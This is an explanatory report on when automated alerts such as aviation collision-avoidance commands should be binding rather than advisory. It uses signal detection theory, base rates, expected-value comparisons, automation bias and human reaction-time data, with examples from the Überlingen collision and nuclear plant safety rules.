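# When automated alerts should become binding rather than advisory: reliability, override and automation bias

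## What does it mean for an alert to be binding?

An automated alert is a signal that a machine gives when its measurements point to a danger. For example, a horn sounds in a cockpit when the wing is close to losing lift, or a warning appears on a doctor's screen when two drugs interact badly. Most alerts are *advisory alerts*, which inform or advise a person, who then decides what to do. A *binding alert* takes that decision away from the person, either as a *mandatory command*, which a rule obliges the person to carry out, or as an *automatic action*, which the machine carries out itself. The choice between advisory and binding matters most when only seconds remain, because checking an alert may use up the time in which acting on it would have helped, but a person who never checks will also carry out the machine's mistakes.

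An encounter between two Qantas Airbus A330s near Adelaide on 20 September 2013 involved both kinds of alert. The westbound crew asked to climb from about 38,000 to 40,000 feet. AeroInside's *Qantas A332 and Qantas A332 near Adelaide on Sep 20th 2013* reports that the controller approved the climb immediately, and that a conflict alert went off at the radar console 24 seconds after the climb began. The controller told the crew to descend again. The incident summary *A332 / A332, en-route, near Adelaide South Australia, 2013* reports that the eastbound crew had been watching the other A330 on their traffic display. They then received a traffic advisory and, 12 seconds after the controller's alert, a command to climb.

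Both messages came from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners carry as a last defence when air traffic control has failed to keep aircraft apart. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes the sequence. A *traffic advisory* (TA) comes 20 to 48 seconds before a predicted collision, depending on altitude, with the spoken words "traffic, traffic". It requires no manoeuvre, but the pilot looks for the other aircraft, perhaps talks to the controller, and prepares for one. If the threat grows, a *resolution advisory* (RA) follows 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision, with words such as "climb, climb" and a display of the vertical speed to fly. The pilot should then disconnect the autopilot and fly that speed by hand.

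So within a few seconds the crew no longer had to work out what to do, only to do it. But pilots can comply with a command to different degrees, and this captain climbed gently. Australian Aviation's *ATSB says TCAS malfunction on a Qantas A330 a mystery*, quoting the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), gives a rate of 800 to 1,000 feet a minute, which people in the cabin were unlikely to notice. Kuchar and Drumm write that TCAS assumes 1,500 feet a minute for a climb command.

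### From information to automatic action

A traffic advisory only gives information. Advice also names an action, as when a car's navigation system proposes a faster route, which the driver can ignore without explaining why to anyone. A mandatory command may use the same words as advice, but it differs in the rule that requires people to follow it and in what happens to them if they don't, both of which are set outside the machine.

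The next step beyond a mandatory command is for the machine to act on its own. The person may still be able to override it. Many cars, for example, brake automatically for an obstacle but release the brakes if the driver steers away or presses hard on the accelerator. Other systems allow no override, such as train-protection systems that brake a train after it has passed a red signal and keep the driver from releasing the brakes while it is still moving. Hospital software has a variant called a *hard stop*, which automatically blocks an action, such as a prescription, until the user satisfies a condition or obtains an exemption.

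Despite its name, the resolution advisory is hard to classify as either advisory or binding. Kuchar and Drumm wrote in 2007 that regulators certify TCAS only as an advisory system and that pilots bear the final responsibility, mainly because TCAS has no data on bad weather, terrain, aircraft without transponders (the radio units that reply to its signals) or the controller's instructions. Yet airlines train pilots to follow a resolution advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and international rules now put it above a controller's instruction. In practice, it is a mandatory command with a safety exception. A duty can be binding and still have exceptions, as long as merely thinking one knows better is not one of them.

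### A person's duty and a machine's act

A mandatory command differs from automatic action because the pilot must still choose to carry it out. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) describes alerting systems with an "executive" role, whose designers assume that the pilot will carry out each command quickly and precisely. TCAS relies on this assumption when two equipped aircraft meet. The two units coordinate by data link so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends, and each unit's calculation assumes that both pilots will comply. A pilot who pauses to weigh the command against other evidence is treating it as information, even if the designers meant it to be binding.

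This reversion is hard to detect. A radar track shows when a pilot disobeys a command, but Pritchett and Hansman point out that when a pilot obeys, nobody can tell whether he or she trusted the command or first re-examined the whole situation and happened to agree. A pilot who re-examines the situation uses time and attention that the system was supposed to save. Designers also can no longer predict what the pilot and the system will do together, because they know the system's algorithm but not how the pilot decides.

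One remedy is to make the command mandatory, but Pritchett and Hansman had reservations about this. They thought the rule would increase obedience but also reduce the pilot to a slow, uninformed part of the control mechanism. Even under such a rule, pilots still see out of the window and hear the radio, and may act on either. Pritchett and Hansman preferred to show pilots the criteria behind each alert, so that the pilots' own conclusions would tend to match it.

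Their objection is strong if the person is there only to move the controls, since a motor would do it sooner. It is weaker where the person knows things the machine cannot detect, because then the exception to the duty is worth having. The two forms of binding alert also fail in different ways. A mandatory command goes through a person, who can refuse it when a mountain is in the way but may also fail to act when they should. An automatic action goes ahead unless somebody notices the error, diagnoses it and intervenes, all within the same few seconds.

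### Levels and stages of automation

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device independently carrying out a function that a human used to perform. Engineers have long wanted a finer measure than "automated" or "manual". The most widely used one is from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles that set out ten levels between full human control and full computer control. Later writers usually cite a slightly revised version of these levels, which follows.

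| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Sets out all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
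| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own logic calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts on everything without regard to the person |

The scale records who chooses and who acts, but not whether a human must follow an alert. A navigation system's route and a resolution advisory both sit at level 4 because each is a single recommendation that a human carries out, yet a driver may ignore the route while a pilot must follow the advisory. A regulator can therefore make an advisory alert mandatory without changing the software or its level on the scale.

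A single number also obscures which part of the work the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages, which are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

TCAS fits this division. It acquires information by interrogating the transponders of nearby aircraft once a second. It analyses the replies by extending each aircraft's path in a straight line and estimating when the two will be closest. To decide, it compares a climb with a descent, assuming that the pilot will start to respond after five seconds, and chooses the direction that leaves the greater separation. It then selects the mildest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough vertical room (at least 400 feet in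 Kuchar and Drumm's worked example). The pilot does all of the implementation. A traffic advisory stops after the second stage and a resolution advisory after the third.

The same grid separates three other devices.

| Device | Acquires and analyses | Decides | Implements | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall warning | Machine | Pilot | Pilot | 1, in effect near 4 |
| Stick pusher | Machine | Machine | Machine | 7 |
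| Automatic brake in a car | Machine | Machine | Machine | 6 or 7 |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. A stall warning, such as a horn or a shaking control column, signals that a stall is near but recommends no action, so strictly it belongs at level 1. In practice it works much like a recommendation, because pilots are already trained to respond by lowering the nose. A stick pusher physically pushes the column forward. It belongs at level 7 because it offers no veto period beforehand, though a pilot can generally pull against it or switch it off. The scale doesn't account for this kind of override either, because its only veto comes before the machine acts.

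The level of an automatic brake varies with the *time budget*, the time between an alert and the last moment at which action still prevents the harm. If the car sounds a warning and brakes only when the driver has not reacted, the warning amounts to a short veto period and the system is at level 6. If a child runs out from between parked cars, there is no time for a warning and the same system is at level 7. For a resolution advisory, the budget is shorter than the 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach, since an airliner needs some of those seconds to change its path.

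### How alerts fail and how people respond

A *miss* is a real danger that triggers no alert. The crew of the westbound A330 near Adelaide experienced one when the other aircraft did not appear on their display and they received neither a traffic advisory nor a resolution advisory. Australian Aviation reports that later in the flight, the A330's TCAS did not show a Boeing 747 and a Boeing 737 that the pilots could see through the window.

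A *false alarm* is an alert when there is no danger, such as when a smoke detector reacts to dust. A *nuisance alert* works as designed, but in a situation where the person sees no need to act. In June 2013, a Boeing 737 crew received a TCAS resolution advisory during a visual approach to Sydney while another 737 approached the parallel runway. The ATSB found that both crews had complied with air traffic control and that the aircraft had kept the required separation. Such approaches regularly produce these alerts because TCAS cannot detect when pilots are keeping their distance by eye. Kuchar and Drumm report 1,725 resolution advisories around Boston in about 190 days of monitoring, or one for every 116 flight hours. This is typically about ten times the rate near European airports, a difference they attribute partly to American use of visual separation.

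The distinction between a faulty alert and one that meets its specification but lacks context matters to an engineer, who would repair a sensor in the first case and look for the missing context in the second. It matters less in the cockpit. Pritchett and Hansman observe that an alert that meets its specification can still look like a failure to the pilot, and they count both kinds as false alarms. Designers can reduce misses by making a system more sensitive, but this normally produces more unnecessary alerts.

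The number of unnecessary alerts depends heavily on the *hazard base rate*, how often the danger is present in the situations the system watches. Kuchar and Drumm give a rate of one in 100 million flight hours for mid-air collisions of jet airliners. When a danger is that rare, even an accurate detector can have a low *positive predictive value*, the share of its alerts that are true.

People respond both to an alert and to its absence. *Compliance* means doing what the alert says when it sounds. In March 2025, for example, Air Force jets bound for a flyover came near a Delta airliner that had just left Washington, and the airline said its crew followed the collision-avoidance system, TCAS (OPB, *Delta plane and Air Force jet ordered to maneuver to avoid collision*, 2025). *Reliance* means taking silence as a sign that all is well, as when a pilot assumes that an empty traffic display means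 no aircraft are nearby. Unnecessary alerts reduce compliance because people come to doubt the next alert, while misses reduce reliance because people go back to checking for themselves when nothing has sounded.

An *override* is a person's refusal, cancellation or reversal of what an alert or automatic action calls for, as when a driver accelerates during automatic braking. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking other evidence. It can lead to a *commission error*, which is acting on a wrong alert, as when a nurse gives the dose on the screen although the chart beside it shows a different one. It can also lead to an *omission error*, which is missing a danger because no alert came, as when a ship's officer stops watching the coastline because the grounding alarm is quiet.

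### Ignoring a correct alert, obeying a wrong one

A person may ignore a correct alert. On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a DHL cargo jet were on a collision course over Überlingen, Germany. Their onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, commanded the Tupolev to climb and the DHL jet to descend. The Tupolev's crew instead followed a controller's instruction to descend, while the DHL crew obeyed TCAS. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

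A person may also obey a wrong alert. Three months earlier, near Darwin, a Boeing 737 was descending at night towards a smaller aircraft in level flight. According to the ATSB report, the 737's captain heard "traffic, traffic" and very soon afterwards a command to descend. He disconnected the autopilot and pitched the nose down to follow the command, and the crew descended through the altitude at which they should have levelled off. The command then reversed to a climb. Nobody was hurt. Because the 737 was the higher aircraft, the investigators would have expected TCAS to call for a climb or a slower descent from the start. They found no evidence of a malfunction but could not rule one out, and the crew may instead have misidentified the spoken warning. It remains unclear which happened, but either error would have put the aircraft on the same path.

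When an alert is binding, people ignore fewer correct alerts but follow more wrong ones. How worthwhile this is depends on how much harm a wrong alert can do. At cruising altitude, an unnecessary climb usually does little more than disrupt other traffic, while ignoring a necessary command can lead to a collision. Near the ground, an unnecessary descent could be fatal. TCAS issues no resolution advisories below 1,000 feet above the ground, partly to spare crews nuisance alerts and partly, Kuchar and Drumm explain, so that its commands do not conflict with the terrain.

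## How reliable must an alert be before obeying it is the better rule?

An alert's reliability depends partly on its *detection threshold*, the reading at which its designer sets the alarm to sound. An engine fire detector, for example, measures temperature. Fires usually produce higher readings than healthy engines do, but the two ranges overlap, because a small fire may barely warm the sensor and a healthy engine under heavy load may heat it a lot. No threshold separates the two completely, so lowering it to miss fewer fires also produces more false alarms.

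*Signal detection theory* describes this trade-off mathematically. Engineers first developed it to set thresholds for radar, and it later became the basis of alerting theory (Hansman, *Information & Signal Detection Theory*, MIT lecture slides). The theory describes a detector by its *hit rate*, the share of real dangers that trigger an alert, and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of safe situations that trigger one. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people work with unreliable aids, gives an example with 100 events, 40 of them dangerous. The machine sounds for 32 of the 40 dangerous events and 24 of the 60 safe ones, so its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 40%.

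Moving the threshold improves one of these rates and worsens the other. To improve both, the designer needs a detector with greater *sensitivity*, written d′, which is the distance between the average reading in danger and the average reading in safety, measured in standard deviations. Schuler describes a d′ of 0 as no better than chance and 5 as nearly perfect. Suppose that both sets of readings follow bell curves of equal width and that d′ is about 4.65. A threshold halfway between the averages then gives a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. If the designer raises the threshold until only 0.01% of safe situations trigger an alert, the hit rate drops to about 82%, so the detector misses about 18 dangers in 100 instead of one. Combining a 99% hit rate with a 0.01% false-alarm rate would require a d′ of about 6.

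### Why most alerts about a rare danger are false

The hit rate is the chance of an alert when there is danger. A person who has just heard an alert needs the reverse, the chance of danger when there is an alert, which is the positive predictive value. In Schuler's example this is 32 out of 56, or 57%. Bayes' rule gives it for any detector:

p = bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]

Here p is the positive predictive value, b is the hazard base rate, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The top of the fraction is the share of all situations that are dangerous and trigger an alert. The bottom is that share plus the share of all situations that are safe but trigger an alert.

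If a hazard is present in 1 of 10,000 encounters, then in a million encounters, 100 are dangerous and 999,900 are safe. A detector with a 99% hit rate catches 99 of the dangerous ones, and its false-alarm rate determines how many of the safe ones also trigger alerts.

| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | About 1% |
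| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | About 50% |

If one encounter in 10,000 is dangerous, a detector that correctly classifies 99% of dangerous encounters and 99% of safe ones still produces about 101 false alerts for each true one, because safe encounters are so much more common. Making false alerts a hundred times rarer raises the share of true alerts to only about half.

Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds, a form that Hansman also gives. The odds of danger after an alert are the odds beforehand multiplied by H/F. In the first row of the table, the alert multiplies odds of 1 to 9,999 by 99, which raises them to 1 to 101. The alert should greatly raise a person's estimate of the danger, even though it is still probably false. The odds form also shows that a device's predictive value depends on how common the danger is. If the same detector watches a place where one encounter in 100 is dangerous, half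 of its alerts are true. An airline or hospital therefore can't work out the predictive value from the manufacturer's specification alone, because it also needs to know how common the danger is where it will use the device.

Rarity also affects what users learn from experience. Pritchett and Hansman point out that when a system monitors for rare events, pilots do not see it work correctly often enough to build trust in it. They do see the unnecessary alerts, so a pilot who judges the device by its record may reasonably conclude that it is usually wrong. Whether the pilot should obey it also depends on the consequences of obeying a false alert and of ignoring a true one.

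### Weighing the costs of mistakes

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should have the job of detecting a failure. It uses *expected value*, the average result of a policy once each possible outcome has been weighted by its probability. The criterion requires the chances of a miss and of a false alarm for both the person and the machine, the prior probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. With these inputs, and if the machine catches more dangers but also raises more false alarms, the standard calculation favours the machine when

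(extra dangers caught) × (cost of a miss) > (extra false alarms) × (cost of a false alarm)

where each cost is measured against the correct decision in the same situation.

Suppose a person watching the million encounters above would miss 20 of the 100 dangers but raise a false alarm in 0.1% of the safe encounters. The machine with the 1% false-alarm rate catches 19 more dangers and raises about 9,000 more false alarms. It is the better detector if a miss is more than about 474 times as bad as a false alarm. It is easy to believe that a mid-air collision is that much worse than a brief unnecessary climb, but hard to believe that a missed appointment is that much worse than an unnecessary reminder.

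Sheridan and Parasuraman add that the method can compare different modes of automation, and they discuss decision criteria other than expected value. These other criteria matter to anyone who thinks an average is a poor guide when one possible outcome is a catastrophe.

Choosing between an advisory and a binding alert is a slightly different problem, because the machine does the detecting in both cases and the difference is in how people respond. The comparison of a mandate with discretion below is original to this report. It applies the same expected-value reasoning to the response after an alert has sounded.

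| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Share of alerts that are true |
| L | Loss that complying with a true alert prevents |
| C | Cost of complying with a false alert |
| h, f | Compliance rates with true and false alerts when people may choose |
| h′, f′ | The same two rates under a mandate |

An alert counts as true here if failing to act on it would lead to harm. *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes* (Winder and Kuchar, 2004) calls an alert unnecessary if no accident would have occurred without it. This comparison counts all such alerts as false, including nuisance alerts, because obeying them prevents no accident.

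Under discretion, an average alert is worth phL − (1 − p)fC. The first term is the harm that people prevent by complying with true alerts, and the second is what they lose by complying with false ones. Under a mandate, the average alert is worth ph′L − (1 − p)f′C. The mandate is therefore better when

pL(h′ − h) > (1 − p)C(f′ − f)

and dividing both sides by (1 − p)C gives

[p/(1 − p)] × (L/C) × (h′ − h) > f′ − f

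The left side is the product of the odds that the alert is true, the ratio of the stakes, and the increase in compliance with true alerts. The right side is the increase in compliance with false alerts.

Suppose 1% of alerts are true, as with the first detector above. When alerts are advisory, people comply with 90% of true alerts and 30% of false ones, and when alerts are binding, they comply with all of them. Out of 10,000 alerts, 100 are true and 9,900 false. The last two columns below give the total benefit in multiples of C.

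| Rule | True alerts obeyed | False alerts obeyed | Benefit if L/C = 10,000 | Benefit if L/C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 90 | 2,970 | 897,030 | 6,030 |
| Mandate | 100 | 9,900 | 990,100 | 100 |

The mandate prevents ten more losses but adds 6,930 needless responses, so it is better when a loss is more than 693 times as bad as a needless response. If a loss is 10,000 times as bad, the left side of the inequality is about 10.1 and the right side is 0.7, so the mandate is better. If it is 100 times as bad, the left side is about 0.1 and discretion is better.

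### When a mostly false alert deserves obedience

In the high-stakes case, people should obey an alert even if it is wrong 99 times out of 100. A mandate would remain the better rule as long as at least about one alert in 1,430 was true. Fire alarms in large buildings work on this principle. Most people who have evacuated for one have never seen a fire, but leaving is a small enough inconvenience that a rule of leaving every time still makes sense. Even with the lower ratio of 100, a mandate would be justified once about 6.5% of the alerts were true. An alert therefore doesn't always have to be right more often than wrong before it becomes binding.

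The answer depends just as much on how well people can tell true alerts from false ones. If they could not tell them apart and complied equally often with both, the mandate in the example would need a ratio of only 99. If they complied with 99% of true alerts and 10% of false ones, it would need a ratio of 8,910. Discretion is valuable because people can make this distinction, which is easier with a clear view of the other aircraft and harder with only a few seconds to look.

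That ability can make a large difference when the ratio is 100. Obeying every alert then yields a total benefit of 100, and ignoring them all yields zero. People who use their judgement achieve 6,030, even though they respond to 2,970 false alerts and ignore ten true ones.

Estimates of h should count cases by whether the harm was avoided, not by whether the pilot complied. A pilot who disregards a command to climb but sees the other aircraft and turns away has still prevented the collision, so a survey that counts only strict compliance will make discretion look worse than it is. A pilot who obeys too late, however, has complied without preventing the collision.

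The quantities p, h and f also depend on one another. Schuler pooled earlier experiments and found that people comply more often as an alert's predictive value rises, so moving the alert threshold may change all three. The inequality also treats each alert separately, so it leaves out the harm that discretion can do when two aircraft receive coordinated commands. One crew's refusal can then lead to a collision even if the other crew obeys, as it did over Überlingen.

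#### Accidents that the response causes

C includes the danger of the evasive manoeuvre itself, so counting only inconveniences such as a spilled drink, a late arrival or wasted fuel underestimates it. Winder and Kuchar give the example of a driver who swerves to avoid a wrongly predicted collision and hits another car. They call this an *induced incident*, one that would not have happened without the alert.

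Even a small risk of this kind can reverse the result. Suppose an accident during a needless manoeuvre is as bad as the accident the alert is meant to prevent. If one needless manoeuvre in 500 ends that way, C is at least L/500, so L/C cannot exceed 500. That is below the dividing line of 693, so discretion is the better rule even if needless manoeuvres do no other harm. A ratio of 10,000 is possible only if at most one needless manoeuvre in 10,000 causes such an accident. Anyone who claims so low a rate needs evidence from tests or simulations, because a company could operate the system for years without seeing enough manoeuvres to check it.

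The harm a false alert does may also change from one minute to the next. In Hansman's example of the engine fire warning, the system suppresses alerts during take-off because a false alarm is especially harmful then. A crew that reacts to a false warning at high speed may try to stop on too little runway, whereas the same warning at cruising altitude leaves time to run through a checklist. Obeying the alert can therefore be a worse policy during take-off even if the sensor is just as accurate. A designer can make an alert binding in some conditions and advisory or silent in others.

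#### Mandates that leave behaviour unchanged

If h′ equals h and f′ equals f, both sides of the inequality are zero and the mandate has no benefit. This could happen because people already obeyed the alert, or because they keep using their own judgement despite the rule.

A mandate can also change the wrong behaviour. Suppose the 10% of true alerts that people fail to act on are ones they misunderstood or did not hear, not ones they chose to ignore. A duty to obey will not help with these, so h′ stays at 90%. But people may now obey false alerts that they would previously have recognised as false. If so, f′ rises and the mandate makes matters worse at any ratio of L to C. A louder horn or a clearer display would have helped more. Before making an alert mandatory, a regulator needs to know why people fail to act on it, as well as how often.

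### What the 70% figure measured

One possible reliability threshold is about 70%, from a 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon. They pooled 35 comparisons from experiments in which people did a task with or without an imperfect automated aid, and concluded that aids less reliable than this tended to do more harm than good. *Separation Management*, a 2012 technical note for the FAA by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, explains how Wickens and Dixon reached that figure. They scored each comparison 1 if people performed significantly better with the aid than without it, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons between several levels of reliability scored 2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line relating the score to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

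Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They replaced the scores with effect sizes, which measure how large a difference was, not just whether it was statistically significant. Their line crossed zero at 65%, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. All the negative effects came from two studies by the same research group using similar tasks, and without them there would have been no crossing point to estimate.

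The larger problem for binding alerts is the definition of reliability. Wickens and Dixon defined it as the share of situations in which the aid was correct, whether it sounded or stayed silent. When danger is rare, silence is correct in nearly all situations. By this measure, the detector that produced 101 false alerts for each true one would be 99% reliable, and a broken alarm that never sounded would be 99.99% reliable. The problem is less obvious in laboratory experiments because, as Schuler notes, researchers make dangers much more common than they are in real life.

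Rein and colleagues examined whether the FAA's Conflict Probe was accurate enough to put on the main radar display of American air traffic controllers. The program predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close. The analysts calculated its reliability in two ways from the same alerts. Its reliability was above the 39% to 72% interval when they counted every pair of aircraft that neither came into conflict nor triggered an alert as a correct prediction, and below the interval when they did not count those pairs.

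Positive predictive value avoids this problem because it is calculated only from cases where the aid gave an alert, but Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable relationship between it and how much people benefited from an aid. In one visual search experiment, people did much better with the aid than without it, even though only 23% of the alerts were true. In a flight simulation where 56% of the alerts were true, people did much worse with the aid than without it. This fits the expected-value argument, in which predictive value is only one of several quantities that matter, though the experiments also differed in many other ways.

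The 70% figure, even if it were precise, could not establish that an alert is good enough to be binding at 80% or too poor to be binding at 60%. The experiments compared having an aid with having none, not a duty to obey with permission to choose. Participants could also see all the raw information that the aid used, and the calculation gave the same weight to a miss and a false alarm. The figure is useful evidence about whether to install an advisory aid for a task in which both errors are about equally common and equally serious.

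People may continue to depend on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable even when they would perform better by ignoring it, as Wickens and Colcombe (2007) note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*.

### Following an alert through to its outcome

An ordinary signal detection curve plots a detector's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. Hansman considers the curve adequate for internal faults such as low oil pressure, where the system is well defined and the alerting logic is fairly fixed. The curve is less suitable for traffic, terrain or weather. An alert about an approaching aircraft may be correct and still fail because the pilot responds slowly or the climb is too weak.

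Kuchar (1995), in *A unified methodology for the evaluation of hazard alerting systems*, developed *system operating curves*, which account for what happens after an alert. To draw one, an analyst models two futures from the moment an alert might sound. In the first, there is no alert and the vehicle continues as before. In the second, the alert sounds and the operator begins to avoid the hazard, with realistic variation in reaction time and vehicle movement. The analyst then calculates the probability of an accident in each.

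An alert can be plotted as a point using two probabilities. The horizontal coordinate is the probability that the alert is unnecessary, meaning that no accident would happen without it. The vertical coordinate is the probability that the alert is successful, meaning that no accident happens after it. An alert can be both, as when a driver responds to it by braking safely for a car that was about to turn off anyway. The ideal point is the top left corner, where every alert is necessary and successful.

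Along the diagonal from bottom left to top right, the probability of an accident is the same with and without the alert. Suppose that an alert is unnecessary 99% of the time, so that doing nothing would lead to an accident in 1% of cases. If the alert is successful 99.5% of the time, it lies above the diagonal and halves the risk to 0.5%. If it is successful only 98% of the time, it lies below the diagonal and doubles the risk to 2%, so people would be safer without it. Winder and Kuchar therefore treat the diagonal as a minimum standard. Aviation's risk ratio similarly compares the danger with a system to the danger without it.

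Being above the diagonal is not enough to justify a mandate, because the curve counts only accidents. It leaves out the other downsides of needless responses, and it compares an alert with no alert rather than with an alert that people may ignore. The curve does provide an estimate of how often the response itself goes wrong, which is the hardest part of C to guess.

*Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles* (Kuchar, 1997) applies the method to cars. A designer can use it to choose a threshold, compare sensors, or find out whether swerving or braking does more to reduce the chance of a collision. Hansman's slides give an example of a car approaching an obstacle. The designer varies the spare time at the moment of the alert, which is the distance to the obstacle minus the total stopping distance, divided by the car's speed. With zero spare time, the driver has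 to respond at once. In the distribution the slides use, the most common reaction time is 1.07 seconds, with a long tail of slower responses, so an alert that leaves enough room for a typical driver may come too late for a slow one. Adding spare time gives more of the slow drivers time to stop, but it also alerts more people who were about to brake anyway.

Designers have no standard point on the curve to aim for. Winder and Kuchar (2000), in *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention*, found few commonly accepted principles behind existing alerting systems. Systems for the same hazard could differ considerably because their designers emphasised different aspects of performance. One team may set the alert to sound as soon as the last safe escape route is threatened, which protects that route but produces many unnecessary alerts. Another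 may wait until the predicted path meets the hazard.

Waiting usually makes an alert more reliable. In their 2004 report, Winder and Kuchar describe an aircraft flying towards a mountain. The alerting system has no information about whether the autopilot's mode will take the aircraft over the summit or into the slope. An immediate alert would be safe but possibly unnecessary. Delaying it until the two paths separate would show whether the crew needs an alert, but there may no longer be room to climb. On a system operating curve, the point representing the alert starts near the top right, moves left as the danger becomes clearer, and eventually drops to the bottom left corner, where the alert is certain to be correct but too late to help.

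One proposed solution is for the system to compare, at each moment, the value of alerting now with the value of waiting, given what further information is likely to arrive and whether there would still be time to act on it. In simulated encounters between two aircraft, this approach equalled or outperformed logic designed by existing methods on accidents and unnecessary alerts. However, it does not remove the trade-off between reliability and timeliness. If a regulator requires an alert to be almost always right before it becomes binding, the alert will come later and may leave too little time to obey it.

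## How little time is too little for a person to decide?

A person who receives an alert has to notice it, understand it, choose an action and carry it out. The vehicle or plant then takes time to respond. The person's time budget is the time left before the harm minus that response time. If the four human steps take longer than the budget, the person has too little time to decide.

The FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022) gives typical times for a pilot who spots another aircraft without an alert. The figures come from the US Naval Aviation Safety Center.

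| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| See an object | 0.1 |
| Recognise it as an aircraft | 1.0 |
| Realise that it is on a collision course | 5.0 |
| Decide whether to turn left or right | 4.0 |
| Move the controls | 0.4 |
| Wait for the aircraft to respond | 2.0 |
| Total | 12.5 |

The pilot spends nine of the 12.5 seconds understanding the situation and deciding what to do. A TCAS resolution advisory can save most of that time because the computer has already predicted the collision and chosen a direction.

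### The pilot model behind TCAS

TCAS chooses a manoeuvre before the pilot reacts, so its designers had to assume how quickly pilots respond. According to SKYbrary's aviation safety page *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025), the standard assumption is that the pilot starts to respond 5 seconds after the first command and accelerates the aircraft up or down at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. If the command then changes, the pilot has 2.5 seconds to start responding. The assumed acceleration rises to 0.35 g if the new command reverses the direction or calls for a faster climb or descent.

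Suppose an airliner in level flight receives a command to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. For 5 seconds its path does not change. It then accelerates upwards at 0.25 × 9.8 = 2.45 metres per second squared, so 8 seconds after the command its vertical speed is

3 × 2.45 = 7.35 metres per second, or about 1,450 feet a minute.

The aircraft has almost reached the required vertical speed, but it has climbed only about 36 feet. After that it gains roughly 25 feet every second.

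Suppose the command comes 25 seconds before the closest approach and the aircraft must gain 400 feet by then. The climb takes about 17.6 seconds, so the pilot has about 7.4 seconds to start it. A pilot who responds in five seconds, as the model assumes, has 2.4 seconds to spare. One who takes the full 12.5 seconds in the FAA's table starts about five seconds too late and gains only about 270 feet by the closest approach.

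Many pilots do not respond as TCAS assumes. Around Boston, Kuchar and Drumm found that only 13% of responses to climb commands began within 5 seconds and reached 1,500 feet a minute. In another 63%, the pilots manoeuvred in the right direction but more slowly or gently than assumed. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, its crew can make up some of the lost separation by moving the opposite way.

A reversed command leaves even less room for delay. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet a minute that receives a command to descend will keep climbing for nearly five seconds and gain another 90 feet, even if the pilot responds exactly as the model assumes. Kuchar and Drumm warn that when only a few seconds remain, such delays can bring the two aircraft closer together.

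### Why an earlier alert is less certain

An earlier alert would give the pilot more time, but TCAS projects flight paths in a straight line, so an error in measured speed causes a larger error in predicted position the further ahead it projects. If the other aircraft's measured vertical speed is off by 200 feet a minute, its predicted height is wrong by about 83 feet after 25 seconds. After two minutes it is wrong by 400 feet, which equals the separation in the example above.

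Pilots also change their paths in ways that the system cannot foresee. Suppose one aircraft is cruising at 10,000 feet while another climbs below it at 1,500 feet a minute, on a converging track. The second crew intends to level off at 9,000 feet, which would leave the normal 1,000 feet between them. A system that looks 60 seconds ahead would give a false alarm when the climbing aircraft passed 8,500 feet. A system that looks 25 seconds ahead would not sound an alert until 9,375 feet, which the aircraft never reaches. At a climb rate of 3,000 feet a minute, though, even the 25-second system would give a false alarm.

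TCAS sometimes waits for greater certainty, which leaves the pilot less time to act. Kuchar and Drumm explain that it withholds a resolution advisory when the other aircraft's track is very uncertain. The earlier traffic advisory avoids part of this problem, because it does little harm if false and, if true, lets the pilot begin to understand the danger before a command follows.

### Nuclear plants and the 30-minute rule

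Many accidents in nuclear plants develop slowly enough for designers to check whether operators could deal with them. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets out what engineers call the 30-minute rule in its guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). If a fault needs a response in less than 30 minutes, the safety system should start automatically. The system should also be able to work without human help for about 30 minutes, for example by holding enough cooling water.

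The 30 minutes start when the control room receives an indication that the plant needs the safety system. During that time operators can detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response. Even if they could be ready in 10 minutes, the designer normally can't count on their action until the 30 minutes have passed. If they need 40 minutes, the designer must use 40. Suppose the safety system must start within 45 minutes and the action itself takes 10. Operators must then be ready by minute 35, which is possible if they need 30 minutes but not if they need 40.

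ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. It reasons that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet know what is happening. The rule therefore also protects the plant from hasty intervention. During the 30 minutes, operators may start a safety system themselves or step in if it fails, but the design should prevent them from disabling a system that is responding correctly to a continuing danger signal.

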